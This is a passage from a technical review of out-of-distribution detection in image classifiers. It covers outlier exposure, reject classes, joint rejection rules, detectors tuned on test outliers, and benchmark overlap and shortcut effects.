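Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR classifiers with the same architecture and schedule, using twice as many outliers as known images in each batch but giving the two groups equal weight. The exception was the energy model, which they made by fine-tuning an ordinary classifier for 10 epochs. They took the training outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset over offensive content.

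They also trained a network with K + 1 outputs. The first K form an ordinary classifier, and the last is a binary discriminator that shares the classifier's features but not its softmax.

The table shows each method's FPR95, which here means the share of outliers it accepts. The averages cover house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of noise, Tiny Images and the other CIFAR dataset. The CIFAR-10 average also includes faces.

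| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning (s1) | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |
| Outlier exposure (s3) | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Reject class (s1) | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class (s2) | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
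| Shared discriminator (s1) | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier (s2) | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% |

All the methods beat ordinary training by a wide margin on average, and none is clearly the best. Using s3 instead of s2 for the reject class or the shared network changed the averages by about 0.1 percentage points, as expected with ten or more classes. Across five settings, which added Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers and a nine-class version of ImageNet, the averages were between 18% and 20% for outlier exposure, the reject class and the shared network, compared with 61% for ordinary training.

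The averages hide poor results on near outliers. The methods trained on outliers accepted less than 3% of the noise and classroom images, which lowers their averages. But when CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, every one of these methods did worse than ordinary training. The shared discriminator had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

The choice of auxiliary outliers made a much larger difference than the choice of method. With Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR photographs, the CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class accepted 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images under s1, down from 72.0% with OpenImages. (The two experiments also used different data augmentation.)

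Sharing features between the classifier and the discriminator, instead of training two separate networks, reduced the proportion of outliers accepted by the combined s3 score from 21.4% to 16.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.9% to 33.1% on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit seems to go to the discriminator, because pairing the shared discriminator with a separately trained classifier worked about as well (16.0% and 33.4%). Learning the classes presumably makes the network keep features that a separately trained discriminator would not use.

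The discriminator can also train on known images that have no class label. In one experiment, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were labelled. Outlier exposure could use only the labelled images. It accepted 86.4% of outliers and classified 72.5% of known images correctly. The shared network used all the images and, with s2 as its score, accepted 29.7% of outliers and classified 86.7% of known images correctly.

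### Why class information works as a hedge

s1 ranks inputs by the density ratio for the auxiliary outliers, so it is guaranteed to be the best score only when the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones. In that case, adding the top class probability makes detection worse whenever it changes the ranking, because it moves ambiguous known inputs such as C down among the outliers.

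The top class probability depends only on the known classes, so it can still be low for an outlier that the discriminator misses. Suppose the discriminator gives a new kind of outlier a 0.95 probability of being in-distribution, and the outlier's top class probability is 0.5. For a known input, the same two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.98. The outlier scores higher under s1 (0.95 against 0.90), but the known input scores higher under s2 (0.88 against 0.48).

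For the reject class, s1 and s2 come from the same trained network, so comparing them shows both sides of this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, switching from s1 to s2 reduced the share of accepted CIFAR-100 images from 72.0% to 55.2% but raised the share of accepted house numbers from 2.4% to 7.5%. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the same switch raised the share of accepted house numbers from 11.6% to 37.1%. The discriminator already detected house numbers well there, so using the class probabilities mostly made detection worse.

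The weight λ determines how much the class information affects s2 and s3. A small λ keeps p(in|x) near 1 for all but the most obvious outliers, so the score stays close to that of an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure accepted 52.4% of outliers with λ = 0.1 and 33.3% with λ = 2. Changing λ had little effect on CIFAR-10.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when the test outliers are unknown, with either a reject class or a shared discriminator. They leave open whether s3 is fundamentally better in some cases. Including the classifier's confidence in s2 doesn't help detect an outlier that the classifier labels confidently, such as the airplane classified as a cat.

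### What the optimum leaves out

These formulas describe the optimum, and a real network can be far from it. Energy-based fine-tuning, the reject probability and the shared discriminator all have s1 as their optimal score, but on CIFAR-100 they accepted 39.5%, 11.6% and 10.8% of images of house numbers, respectively. The energy model's shorter training may explain some of the gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to the optimum can be arbitrarily slow, and that each method may be biased towards some solutions along the way.

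For inputs unlike anything in training, the in-distribution and outlier densities can both be zero. p(in|x) is then zero divided by zero, and any output is equally optimal. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore suggest auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers every possible image. This defines p(in|x) everywhere, but a finite sample cannot fill the space, so the output in the gaps still depends on how the network extrapolates.

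### Rejecting likely mistakes as well as outliers

AUROC and FPR95 penalize a detector for rejecting the blurred animal. The user may want that rejection, since the classifier would mislabel 35% of such inputs. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) asked what a system should reject if outliers and wrong labels are both harmful.

Let a wrong label cost 1, let rejecting a known input cost c, and let labelling an outlier cost d. Rejecting an outlier is free. As before, π is the share of outliers and r(x) is the density ratio. Around x, accepting costs

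(1 − π)p_in(x)[1 − t(x)] + πp_out(x)d,

and rejecting costs (1 − π)p_in(x)c. Dividing both by (1 − π)p_in(x) gives the rule: reject when

[1 − t(x)] + d × π/(1 − π) × r(x) > c.

The first term is the expected classification error, and the second is the density ratio multiplied by a constant. Neither can replace the other, because the expected error can be low for an outlier, as it is for the airplane, and the density ratio is the same for a clear cat and a blurred one if outliers are equally rare around both.

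Suppose c = 0.2, d = 1 and one input in ten is an outlier, so the constant is 1/9.

- A blurred animal with a top class probability of 0.55 has an expected error of 0.45. The system rejects it even if the density ratio is zero.
- An airplane with a top class probability of 0.95 and a density ratio of 9 gets 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, so the system rejects it too.
- An input with an expected error of 0.12 and a density ratio of 0.9 gets 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. The system rejects it although neither term exceeds 0.2 alone.

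Without outliers, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the classifier never makes mistakes, it becomes a threshold on the density ratio.

The s2 score is the probability that x belongs to a known class and that the label is correct, so 1 − s2(x) is the probability that accepting x is an error. If every error, including labelling an outlier, has a loss of 1 and every rejection, even of an outlier, has a loss of c, the best rule is to reject x when s2(x) is below 1 − c, provided outliers are as common in use as in training. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) starts from the same principle, that when all errors have the same loss, the best score is the probability of error and not a measure of uncertainty such as entropy.

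Costs are often hard to state in common units, so Franc and colleagues give two alternatives. The first, which doesn't require knowing π, minimizes the error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs while accepting at least a set share of in-distribution inputs and at most a set share of outliers. The second replaces the limit on outliers with a minimum share of in-distribution inputs among all accepted inputs, so it depends on π. In both cases, the best rule again adds a multiple of the density ratio to the expected error and compares the sum with a threshold, and the constraints determine only the multiplier and the threshold.

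They illustrate the conflict with three known classes on a line, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and outliers packed tightly around 3. The classifier is most likely to make mistakes between the centres, but the outliers lie in the middle of a class, where the classifier is confident. The detector had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The density ratio had the best AUROC, 0.88, but thresholding it left an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known inputs. Adding the two terms with the best multiplier lowered the error rate to 13.3%. The expected error alone could not meet the limits.

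The gain on real images was much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the maximum softmax probability gave an error rate of 0.68% on accepted images when the detector accepted 80% of known ones. Adding a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples reduced it to 0.65%. Part of this gain comes from the design of the comparison, because the multiplier on the added score could be tuned on a sample containing labelled outliers, and a multiplier of zero gives the original score.

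### Estimating the joint rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form and offer two ways to estimate it. The "black-box" estimator trains on known data only. It uses the maximum softmax probability for the expected error and an existing outlier score in place of the density ratio. The "loss-based" estimator trains a classifier and a discriminator on known and wild data.

Wild data contain known inputs as well as outliers, so the discriminator's output needs a correction. If 90% of the wild data are in-distribution, the discriminator learns the ratio 0.9 + 0.1 × r(x). An output of 1.8 means a density ratio r(x) of (1.8 − 0.9)/0.1 = 9. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the 90% from the average output on inputs that are certainly not outliers.

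They also describe a version with a reject class, in which known inputs count partly as examples of that class. With a rejection cost of 0.2, each known input appears once with its own label and again with the reject label at a weight of 0.8. For an input that cannot be an outlier, the reject class is then the most probable whenever every known class has a probability below 0.8, which is Chow's rule. Outliers add weight to the reject class in proportion to the density ratio. Picking the most probable class, including the reject class, therefore carries out the joint rule.

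Narasimhan and colleagues penalized accepting an outlier three times as heavily as a wrong label, and averaged the penalty over different rejection rates. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the loss-based estimator was best on five of seven outlier sets when the wild outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. When the sources differed, a black-box estimator was best in seven of ten comparisons, even though it was trained without outliers. They attribute this to poor estimates of the density ratio. But the black-box estimator depends just as much on its outlier score. On ImageNet, one such score gave the best results on five of eight outlier sets, while another made the joint rule worse than the maximum softmax probability on all eight.

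Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) give an explicit formula for the multiplier in *SCOD*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper. They minimize (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted known inputs plus α times the share of outliers accepted, while accepting at least a share φ of known inputs. The multiplier is then αφ/(1 − α), which is 0.9 when α = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. They also prove that no method can learn the best rule from known data alone without assumptions about the distributions, which extends the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues to this problem.

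Franc and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet with density ratios learned from an unlabelled mixture that was half outliers. On one set of difficult outliers, the rule's average combined risk was 6.4%, compared with 17.5% for the maximum softmax probability. SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis that multiplies two scores instead of adding them, had a risk of 14.3% with the same density ratios. The density ratio alone did worse than the maximum softmax probability on three of five outlier sets, even when they learned it from labelled outliers, because it accepted so many known images that the classifier mislabels.

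The training outliers came from the same datasets as the test outliers, which is the most favourable case. When Franc and colleagues replaced the learned ratio with existing outlier scores, the lowest risk on the difficult set was 17.0%, barely better than the baseline. SIRC sometimes beat the sum in these tests. The theorem supports the sum only when both of its terms are accurate.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if each score passes its own threshold. This is easier to set up than a weighted sum, but it is not optimal. With both thresholds at 0.2, it would accept the input above whose terms were 0.12 and 0.10.

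They focus mainly on evaluation. They count an acceptance as correct only if the input is in-distribution and the model classifies it correctly, and they report the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) over all pairs of thresholds. On CIFAR-100, they compared ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but it was worse at separating its own mistakes from its correct predictions. Ordinary training had the higher F1 score.

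Two thresholds can't do worse than one on the data used to choose them, since a threshold set low enough has no effect, so the size of the improvement is more informative than whether there is one. Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding an outlier score to the maximum softmax probability helped considerably with far outliers but only marginally with near ones.

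## How much do reported results depend on having seen the test outliers?

A detector can depend on the test outliers even if its classifier never trained on them, because researchers may use a sample of those outliers to choose the detector's settings. They did this for three influential early methods: ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a classifier trained with generated outliers.

### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which uses an ordinary trained classifier and changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, and it shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. This shift tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of outliers.

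The temperature can change how inputs rank. Suppose one image has the logits 5, 0 and 0, and another 6, 3 and −6. With T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.987 and 0.953, so the first image looks more in-distribution. With T = 1,000, they are 0.3344 and 0.3350, so the order reverses. At high temperatures the ranking depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5 for the first image and 7.5 for the second. Which ranking is better depends on the logits that outliers produce.

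Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each test outlier dataset. They tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, kept the pair that accepted the fewest of these outliers while accepting 95% of known images, and tested it on the rest of that dataset. With this tuning, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 4.3% of cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs, compared with 34.7% for the baseline.

With only 210 combinations and 1,000 images, there is little risk of fitting the settings to individual images, but the detector changes with the outlier dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original procedure produces a separate value of ε for each outlier dataset, and proposes a search that needs no outliers. A detector in use could not switch between these values, because choosing one would require identifying the kind of outlier before determining whether the input was an outlier.

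Liang and colleagues measured how much tuning on the wrong outliers worsens detection. For the CIFAR-10 classifier above, six of the seven outlier datasets led to the same settings. The exception was a set of cropped scenes, for which the best ε was zero. Using the cropped scenes' settings on resized Tiny ImageNet photographs raised the share of accepted outliers from 7.5% to 14.9%, and using the other settings on the cropped scenes raised it from 8.1% to 13.8%. Both rates are still far below the baseline's roughly 40%, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. But the test covered a narrow range, since two of the datasets were noise and five were photographs of objects or scenes.

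### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its distance from the nearest class in feature space:

M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here f(x) is the vector of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix that all classes share. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where known images vary a lot. Computing this score requires only known images.

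The full detector adds two parts that need tuning. It perturbs the input much as ODIN does, and it computes M(x) at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. The researchers tuned both parts on a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of known and outlier datasets. They set the weights by training a logistic regression to separate known images from outliers. The final score therefore comes from a small binary classifier that takes the layer scores as inputs and was trained on outliers from the test dataset.

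They also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are known images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, instead of real outliers. The table shows the percentage of test outliers that each detector caught while accepting 95% of known images. All the results are for ResNet networks.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
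|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 45.4% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

Access to the test outliers made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 against scenes but a very large difference for CIFAR-100 against house numbers. In the second case, ODIN did worse than the baseline without that access. In the first row, the last-layer distance without the two additions caught 54.5% of house numbers. The additions raised this to 96.4% when tuned on house numbers and to 75.8% when tuned on adversarial images, so about half of their benefit depended on having real house numbers.

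The 2018 paper concludes that the Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance when tuned without real outliers, and even beats ODIN tuned with them. It beats ODIN in 15 of the paper's 18 comparisons, and the outliers in the other three are images of house numbers.

Adversarial images may be a poor substitute for outliers. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tuned every detector on random noise to avoid favouring any test set. Temperature scaling and input perturbation, the two parts of ODIN, still worked best on ImageNet and on a large collection of scenes. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that noise and most photographs led to the same settings for CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector was at a disadvantage in Roady and colleagues' comparison because they used only its last layer, to avoid training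 the layer weights on outliers.

### A separate network for each outlier dataset

The uniform-target loss from 2017, which later became outlier exposure, came with a method for generating outliers, so the classifier trains on no real ones. A second network learns alongside the classifier to produce images near the edges of the known classes, and the classifier learns to give these images equal probability for every known class.

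Lee and colleagues used real outliers to choose their training settings. For each test outlier dataset, they used 1,000 images to choose the weight of the outlier term from 21 values, the batch size from two and the learning rate from three. Because these settings affect training, choosing them separately for each dataset can produce a different network for each kind of outlier. Lee and colleagues also reported the best test result for each method. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they reported that the share of scenes detected rose from 14.0% with ordinary training to 39.1%.

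Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method with its default settings and a single network for all test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896, but the false-alarm rate at 95% detection also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.693. The network architecture and test sets also differed from those in the 2017 paper, so tuning may explain only part of the difference in results.

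### A test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues designed a protocol called OD-test to measure how well a detector copes with outliers that nobody used to build it. It has three steps:

1. Train whatever the method needs, such as a classifier, on a source dataset.
2. Fit the rejection rule with held-out source images and a second dataset of outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on an equal mix of new source images and outliers from a third dataset.

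The second step sets one threshold for the maximum softmax probability, a threshold plus the temperature and ε for ODIN, and every weight in a network for a binary discriminator.

The study compared fourteen methods, several in more than one version, on seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. It tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets. For comparison, it also ran the usual evaluation on all 46 possible pairs, with the outliers for fitting and testing drawn from the same dataset.

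The methods with the most freedom in the second step were the most prone to inflated results in the usual evaluation. For example, the binary discriminator dropped to 68%, as described earlier. ODIN did best on high-dimensional images, but its average accuracy was below 80% (guessing gives 50%). Comparing an image's pixels with those of the nearest training image was more accurate on average than thresholding the top probability.

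OD-test measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, so accuracy can drop because the threshold is badly placed or because the outliers are harder to detect. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 2, fitted to outliers from N(4, 1), correctly classifies 97.7% of an equal mix of inliers and outliers. If the test outliers come from N(2, 1) instead, accuracy falls to 73.9%. Moving the threshold to 1, the best value for these outliers, would raise it to 84.1%. About 10 points of the drop therefore come from the threshold and the other 14 from the harder outliers. AUROC would reflect only the harder outliers. Setting the threshold from known images alone, so that 95% of them pass, avoids fitting it to the wrong outliers.

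### Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers

Using different outlier datasets for training and testing does not help much if they contain the same things. The most obvious overlap is identical images, which Hendrycks and colleagues removed from their auxiliary data.

Deleting the CIFAR images from Tiny Images leaves other photographs from the same source, very likely showing many of the same classes. This may be why Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier accepted far fewer CIFAR-100 images after training with Tiny Images than with OpenImages. The overlap can also do harm, because a web collection contains pictures of the known classes too, which teach the network to treat some cats, for example, as outliers. Because its creators have withdrawn Tiny Images, new methods have to use other auxiliary data. A new method may therefore score worse than the published figures for outlier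 exposure only because its auxiliary outliers are less like the CIFAR images.

Roady and colleagues went further and removed whole classes shared by ImageNet and their scene collection before using each dataset as outliers for the other. They warn that it has become very hard to find outliers that contain none of the known classes when there are a thousand or more. Comparing labels isn't enough to rule out overlap, because a photograph labelled "kitchen" may show a refrigerator, which is an ImageNet class.

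Pretraining can cause the same problem. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so a network pretrained on the ImageNet classes and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has already trained on labelled examples of the Tiny ImageNet classes. A good result with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers then shows that the network can recognise things outside its current task, but is little evidence that it can detect things absent from all its training data. For models pretrained on very large web collections, it may be impractical to find out which classes are new to them. Overlap between the pretraining data and the test outliers matters less to someone who will deploy the same pretrained model, provided that pretraining also covered the outliers it will encounter in use.

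### Rules in current benchmarks

The 2023 version of OpenOOD separates auxiliary and test outliers by class, but not by source.

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a stricter benchmark of 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings and motion-sensor data. Each dataset in turn supplies the known classes, and the others supply the outliers. Datasets with the same type of signal count as near outliers and the rest as far outliers. A detector tested on near outliers may train only on far ones, and vice versa. Lunardi et al. argue that without this rule, a model could memorise features of the test datasets and appear to generalise.

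Auxiliary outliers helped only a little under this rule. On the multichannel signal collection, the paper's new method accepted 6.05% of near outliers without auxiliary data and 4.94% with it. For far outliers, auxiliary data made the result slightly worse, raising the share accepted from 3.30% to 4.21%. In that case, the near outliers available for training are fewer and less varied.

Splitting the data by dataset name doesn't rule out every cue shared by auxiliary and test outliers. To fit a network's input format, Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shorten each outlier series to the length of the known series, and drop or copy channels. This processing may leave traces in both sets of outliers that the known data lack. The split can also make scores too low. The benchmark includes two freezer datasets that appear to be the same task with training sets of different sizes, and both list 2,850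 test recordings. When one supplies the known classes, the other's recordings count as near outliers, and a detector loses points for sensibly accepting them.

### When tuning on known outliers is legitimate

Tuning on the same kind of outliers used in the test is reasonable if the system will receive that kind in use. For example, the operators of a machine that reads handwritten digits may know from its records that nearly all its unwanted inputs are letters. They can collect letters, tune the detector on some and test it on others. The result is a fair estimate of how well the detector will handle letters, provided that the two samples come from different writers and that future letters resemble them.

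The operators also need one group of settings for all the outliers they expect. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, someone expecting both cropped scenes and resized Tiny ImageNet photographs would have to choose between two detectors. One accepts 13.8% of the scenes and 7.5% of the photographs, and the other accepts 8.1% of the scenes and 14.9% of the photographs. The separately tuned figures, 8.1% for scenes and 7.5% for photographs, come from different detectors.

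The best use of known outliers depends on how many are available. ODIN's error rates settled once the tuning set had about 1,000 images, so a sample of that size is enough to choose its two settings. With many more examples, operators can train a reject class or a discriminator. If the sample may not represent all future outliers, Shafaei and colleagues recommend making it as varied as possible and choosing a method less likely to overfit to it. To check how well this works, operators can exclude one kind of outlier from both training and tuning, then test on it.

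## What happens when the training outliers are unlike the test outliers?

Auxiliary outliers rarely match the outliers that turn up later, so the boundary a detector learns from them must also work for outliers of other kinds. In the bell-curve example, the boundary worked for new outliers on the same side of the known data as the training outliers and failed for those on the opposite side. Experiments on images have had both outcomes, sometimes with the same training outliers.

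### Keyboards, porcupines and hamsters

Li and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a reject class. They tested it on the remaining classes. The reject class worked for bottles and cans, but the network could not reliably reject hamsters and mice. They conclude that a reject class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers.

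A likely reason is that porcupines were the only animals in the training data. The classifier could recognise them by any feature that animals share, and hamsters have those features too. With only two kinds of training outlier, neither an animal, the experiment almost guarantees this failure, so it is weaker evidence about a reject class trained on thousands of kinds of image.

The similarity measure is also rough because Li and colleagues compared the classes using vectors from BERT, a language model, and so measured the similarity of words rather than pictures. For example, the CIFAR-100 class "mouse" refers to the animal, but the word can also mean a computer device.

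Li and colleagues' second argument for expecting little from outlier exposure concerns the features of networks trained on ImageNet. When they used the outliers to choose which feature directions a Mahalanobis detector should keep, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers they tested, this closed nearly all of the gap to a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers. But directions chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

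The experiment shows that detecting different outliers requires different cues, but it doesn't rule out a network learning several cues at once, because these networks were never trained on outliers and keeping only a few directions discards the rest.

### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a network solves its training task with a cue that has little to do with the intended distinction. If the known images come from one dataset and the auxiliary outliers from another, the network may tell them apart by sharpness, cropping or traces of compression, without learning anything about their classes.

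The 2025 paper on predictive sample assignment describes this risk for images. Formatting seems to play the same role in text, since Hendrycks and colleagues' detectors improved when the auxiliary sentences looked more like the training data.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because their test outliers also tend to come from other datasets. Shen and colleagues' per-dataset results suggest how much this can matter. The table shows the share of outliers each method accepted when CIFAR-10 was the known data. The last three methods used the same auxiliary training images, from Tiny ImageNet.

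| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | Energy score, no fine-tuning | Energy-based fine-tuning | Outlier exposure | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 53.6% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 60.8% | 40.2% | 58.4% | 44.9% | 8.3% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 53.2% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 11.3% |

Outlier exposure caught every outlier from LSUN but missed 45% of those from Places365, although both datasets consist mostly of photographs of scenes. The content of the pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Shrinking a photograph to CIFAR's format leaves traces that depend on the software, and the resized LSUN images may share such traces with the Tiny ImageNet images. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the experiment did not test it.

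Energy-based fine-tuning with training outliers lowered the energy score's AUROC on Places365 from 0.899 to 0.683, but made it perfect on the resized LSUN images. RecOE used the same training outliers and accepted only 8.3% of the Places365 images, so the harm from a mismatch also depends on the method.

A source shortcut does the most harm when the test outliers share a source with the known data. This may explain why, in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-100 classifier became worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 images when it was trained with OpenImages photographs as outliers. A detector that has learned to recognise the look of CIFAR images would accept images from both datasets.

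### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

Training on outliers can also make a classifier worse at labelling known classes whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using images from 597 other classes as the outliers. They tested both networks on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of the same kinds of object, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and heavy compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%.

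Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training a model to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. But accuracy depends only on which class the model scores highest, so lower confidence alone would not reduce it. The training must also have changed the highest-scoring class for some inputs.

A shortcut based on image source could explain part of this. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. If the network learned to give flat predictions for anything that looks like an ImageNet image, it would also give them for an ImageNet dog, and small errors could then change which class scores highest. The shortcut can't explain the loss on damaged CIFAR images, which come from the same source as the in-distribution training data.

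The damage varies between studies. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, but in Shen and colleagues' experiments outlier exposure lowered it only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, while Li and colleagues used outliers throughout 100 epochs of training. Long exposure isn't always harmful, though, since Hendrycks and colleagues got their lowest error rate by using outliers from the start.

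### Outlier exposure on larger and finer tasks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that outlier exposure was the best training method on small benchmarks but lost its lead on harder ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. On CIFAR-100, the average rose only from 0.787 to 0.796, with large gains on house numbers and textures but losses on three other datasets.

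The harder tests used ImageNet and three datasets with fine-grained classes. The test outliers were new classes of the same general kind, such as bird species missing from the training data, and were split into an easy and a hard group. The auxiliary outliers were either scenes from Places or photographs from YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images. The table gives the AUROC for each group, with the highest logit as the score.

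| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, scenes | Outlier exposure, Flickr photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.794 / 0.726 |
| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.752 / 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.910 / 0.787 | 0.840 / 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.826 | 0.884 / 0.792 | 0.742 / 0.666 |

Using scene images as training outliers helped slightly on ImageNet, but every other result with outlier exposure was worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues describe this as a problem of scale, but the bird collection has only 200 species, including those held out. The problem there seems to be that the classes differ too finely, because training on images of kitchens and beaches doesn't help a network tell two kinds of sparrow apart.

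Their explanation is that the auxiliary outliers were too far from the test outliers. To measure this, they scaled the features of each test outlier to length one and computed the average distance to its nearest neighbours among the auxiliary images. Networks trained with outlier exposure did worse as this distance grew. A second measure, which compares the two distributions as a whole, gave the same result. The nearest neighbours of a test outlier were auxiliary images for the small benchmarks, but often weren't for ImageNet.

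This is a correlation over a handful of datasets, and some outliers are simply harder for every detector. Wang and colleagues also ran a more direct test by changing only the auxiliary data for their CIFAR classifiers. They replaced 300,000 random images, a sample of Tiny Images, with the Flickr photographs. These are the AUROCs with the maximum softmax probability as the score:

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Trained with Tiny Images | Trained with Flickr photographs |
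|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets, average | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Four held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 0.918 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.912 |

Training on the Flickr photographs gave nearly the full benefit when the test outliers came from datasets other than CIFAR, but it was worse than training without outliers when they came from the CIFAR datasets. Unlike Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, the Flickr photographs could only train the network to reject pictures that look different from CIFAR.

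Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy under changes of style, counting a decision as correct if the system accepted an image and labelled it correctly, or rejected an outlier that it would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, 66.1% of decisions were correct after ordinary training and 62.3% after outlier exposure with Flickr photographs. Li and colleagues also found a loss, but a larger one.

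### RecOE and the full ImageNet

By November 2026, RecOE had restored an average advantage for outlier training on ImageNet over Mahalanobis++, which doesn't train on outliers. The results vary enormously between individual test sets. RecOE's auxiliary images came from a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

| Test outliers | Accepted by Mahalanobis++ | Accepted by RecOE |
|---|---|---|
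| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 66.2% | 30.7% |
| Scenes (Places) | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Textures | 5.7% | 55.1% |

The larger ImageNet contains many kinds of plants and animals but probably few pictures of bare texture, so the gains are greatest where the training outliers probably offered the best coverage. Surprisingly, three other methods trained on outliers accepted between 56% and 61% of the texture images, while three of the four methods without outlier training in the same comparison accepted fewer than 10%. Training on outliers from thousands of classes therefore did not ensure good detection of an easy kind of outlier.

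Shen and colleagues also tried a setting where the known classes and the auxiliary outliers both came from ImageNet, with 100 classes as the known data and 800 others as outliers. This removes most of the differences in format between the two groups. RecOE accepted fewer test outliers than outlier exposure but had a lower AUROC. This can happen if RecOE pushes more outliers below the threshold while the ones it misses score higher than many known images.

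Shen and colleagues conclude that RecOE does not depend solely on a varied auxiliary dataset. But it accepted 63.6% of the outliers, compared with 36.3% in the main experiment, which had ten times as many known classes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the increase comes from losing the source cue. The test outliers came from other datasets in both experiments, so recognising ImageNet's format would have helped a detector, but this training setup gave it no reason to learn to do so.

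### When a few outliers are enough

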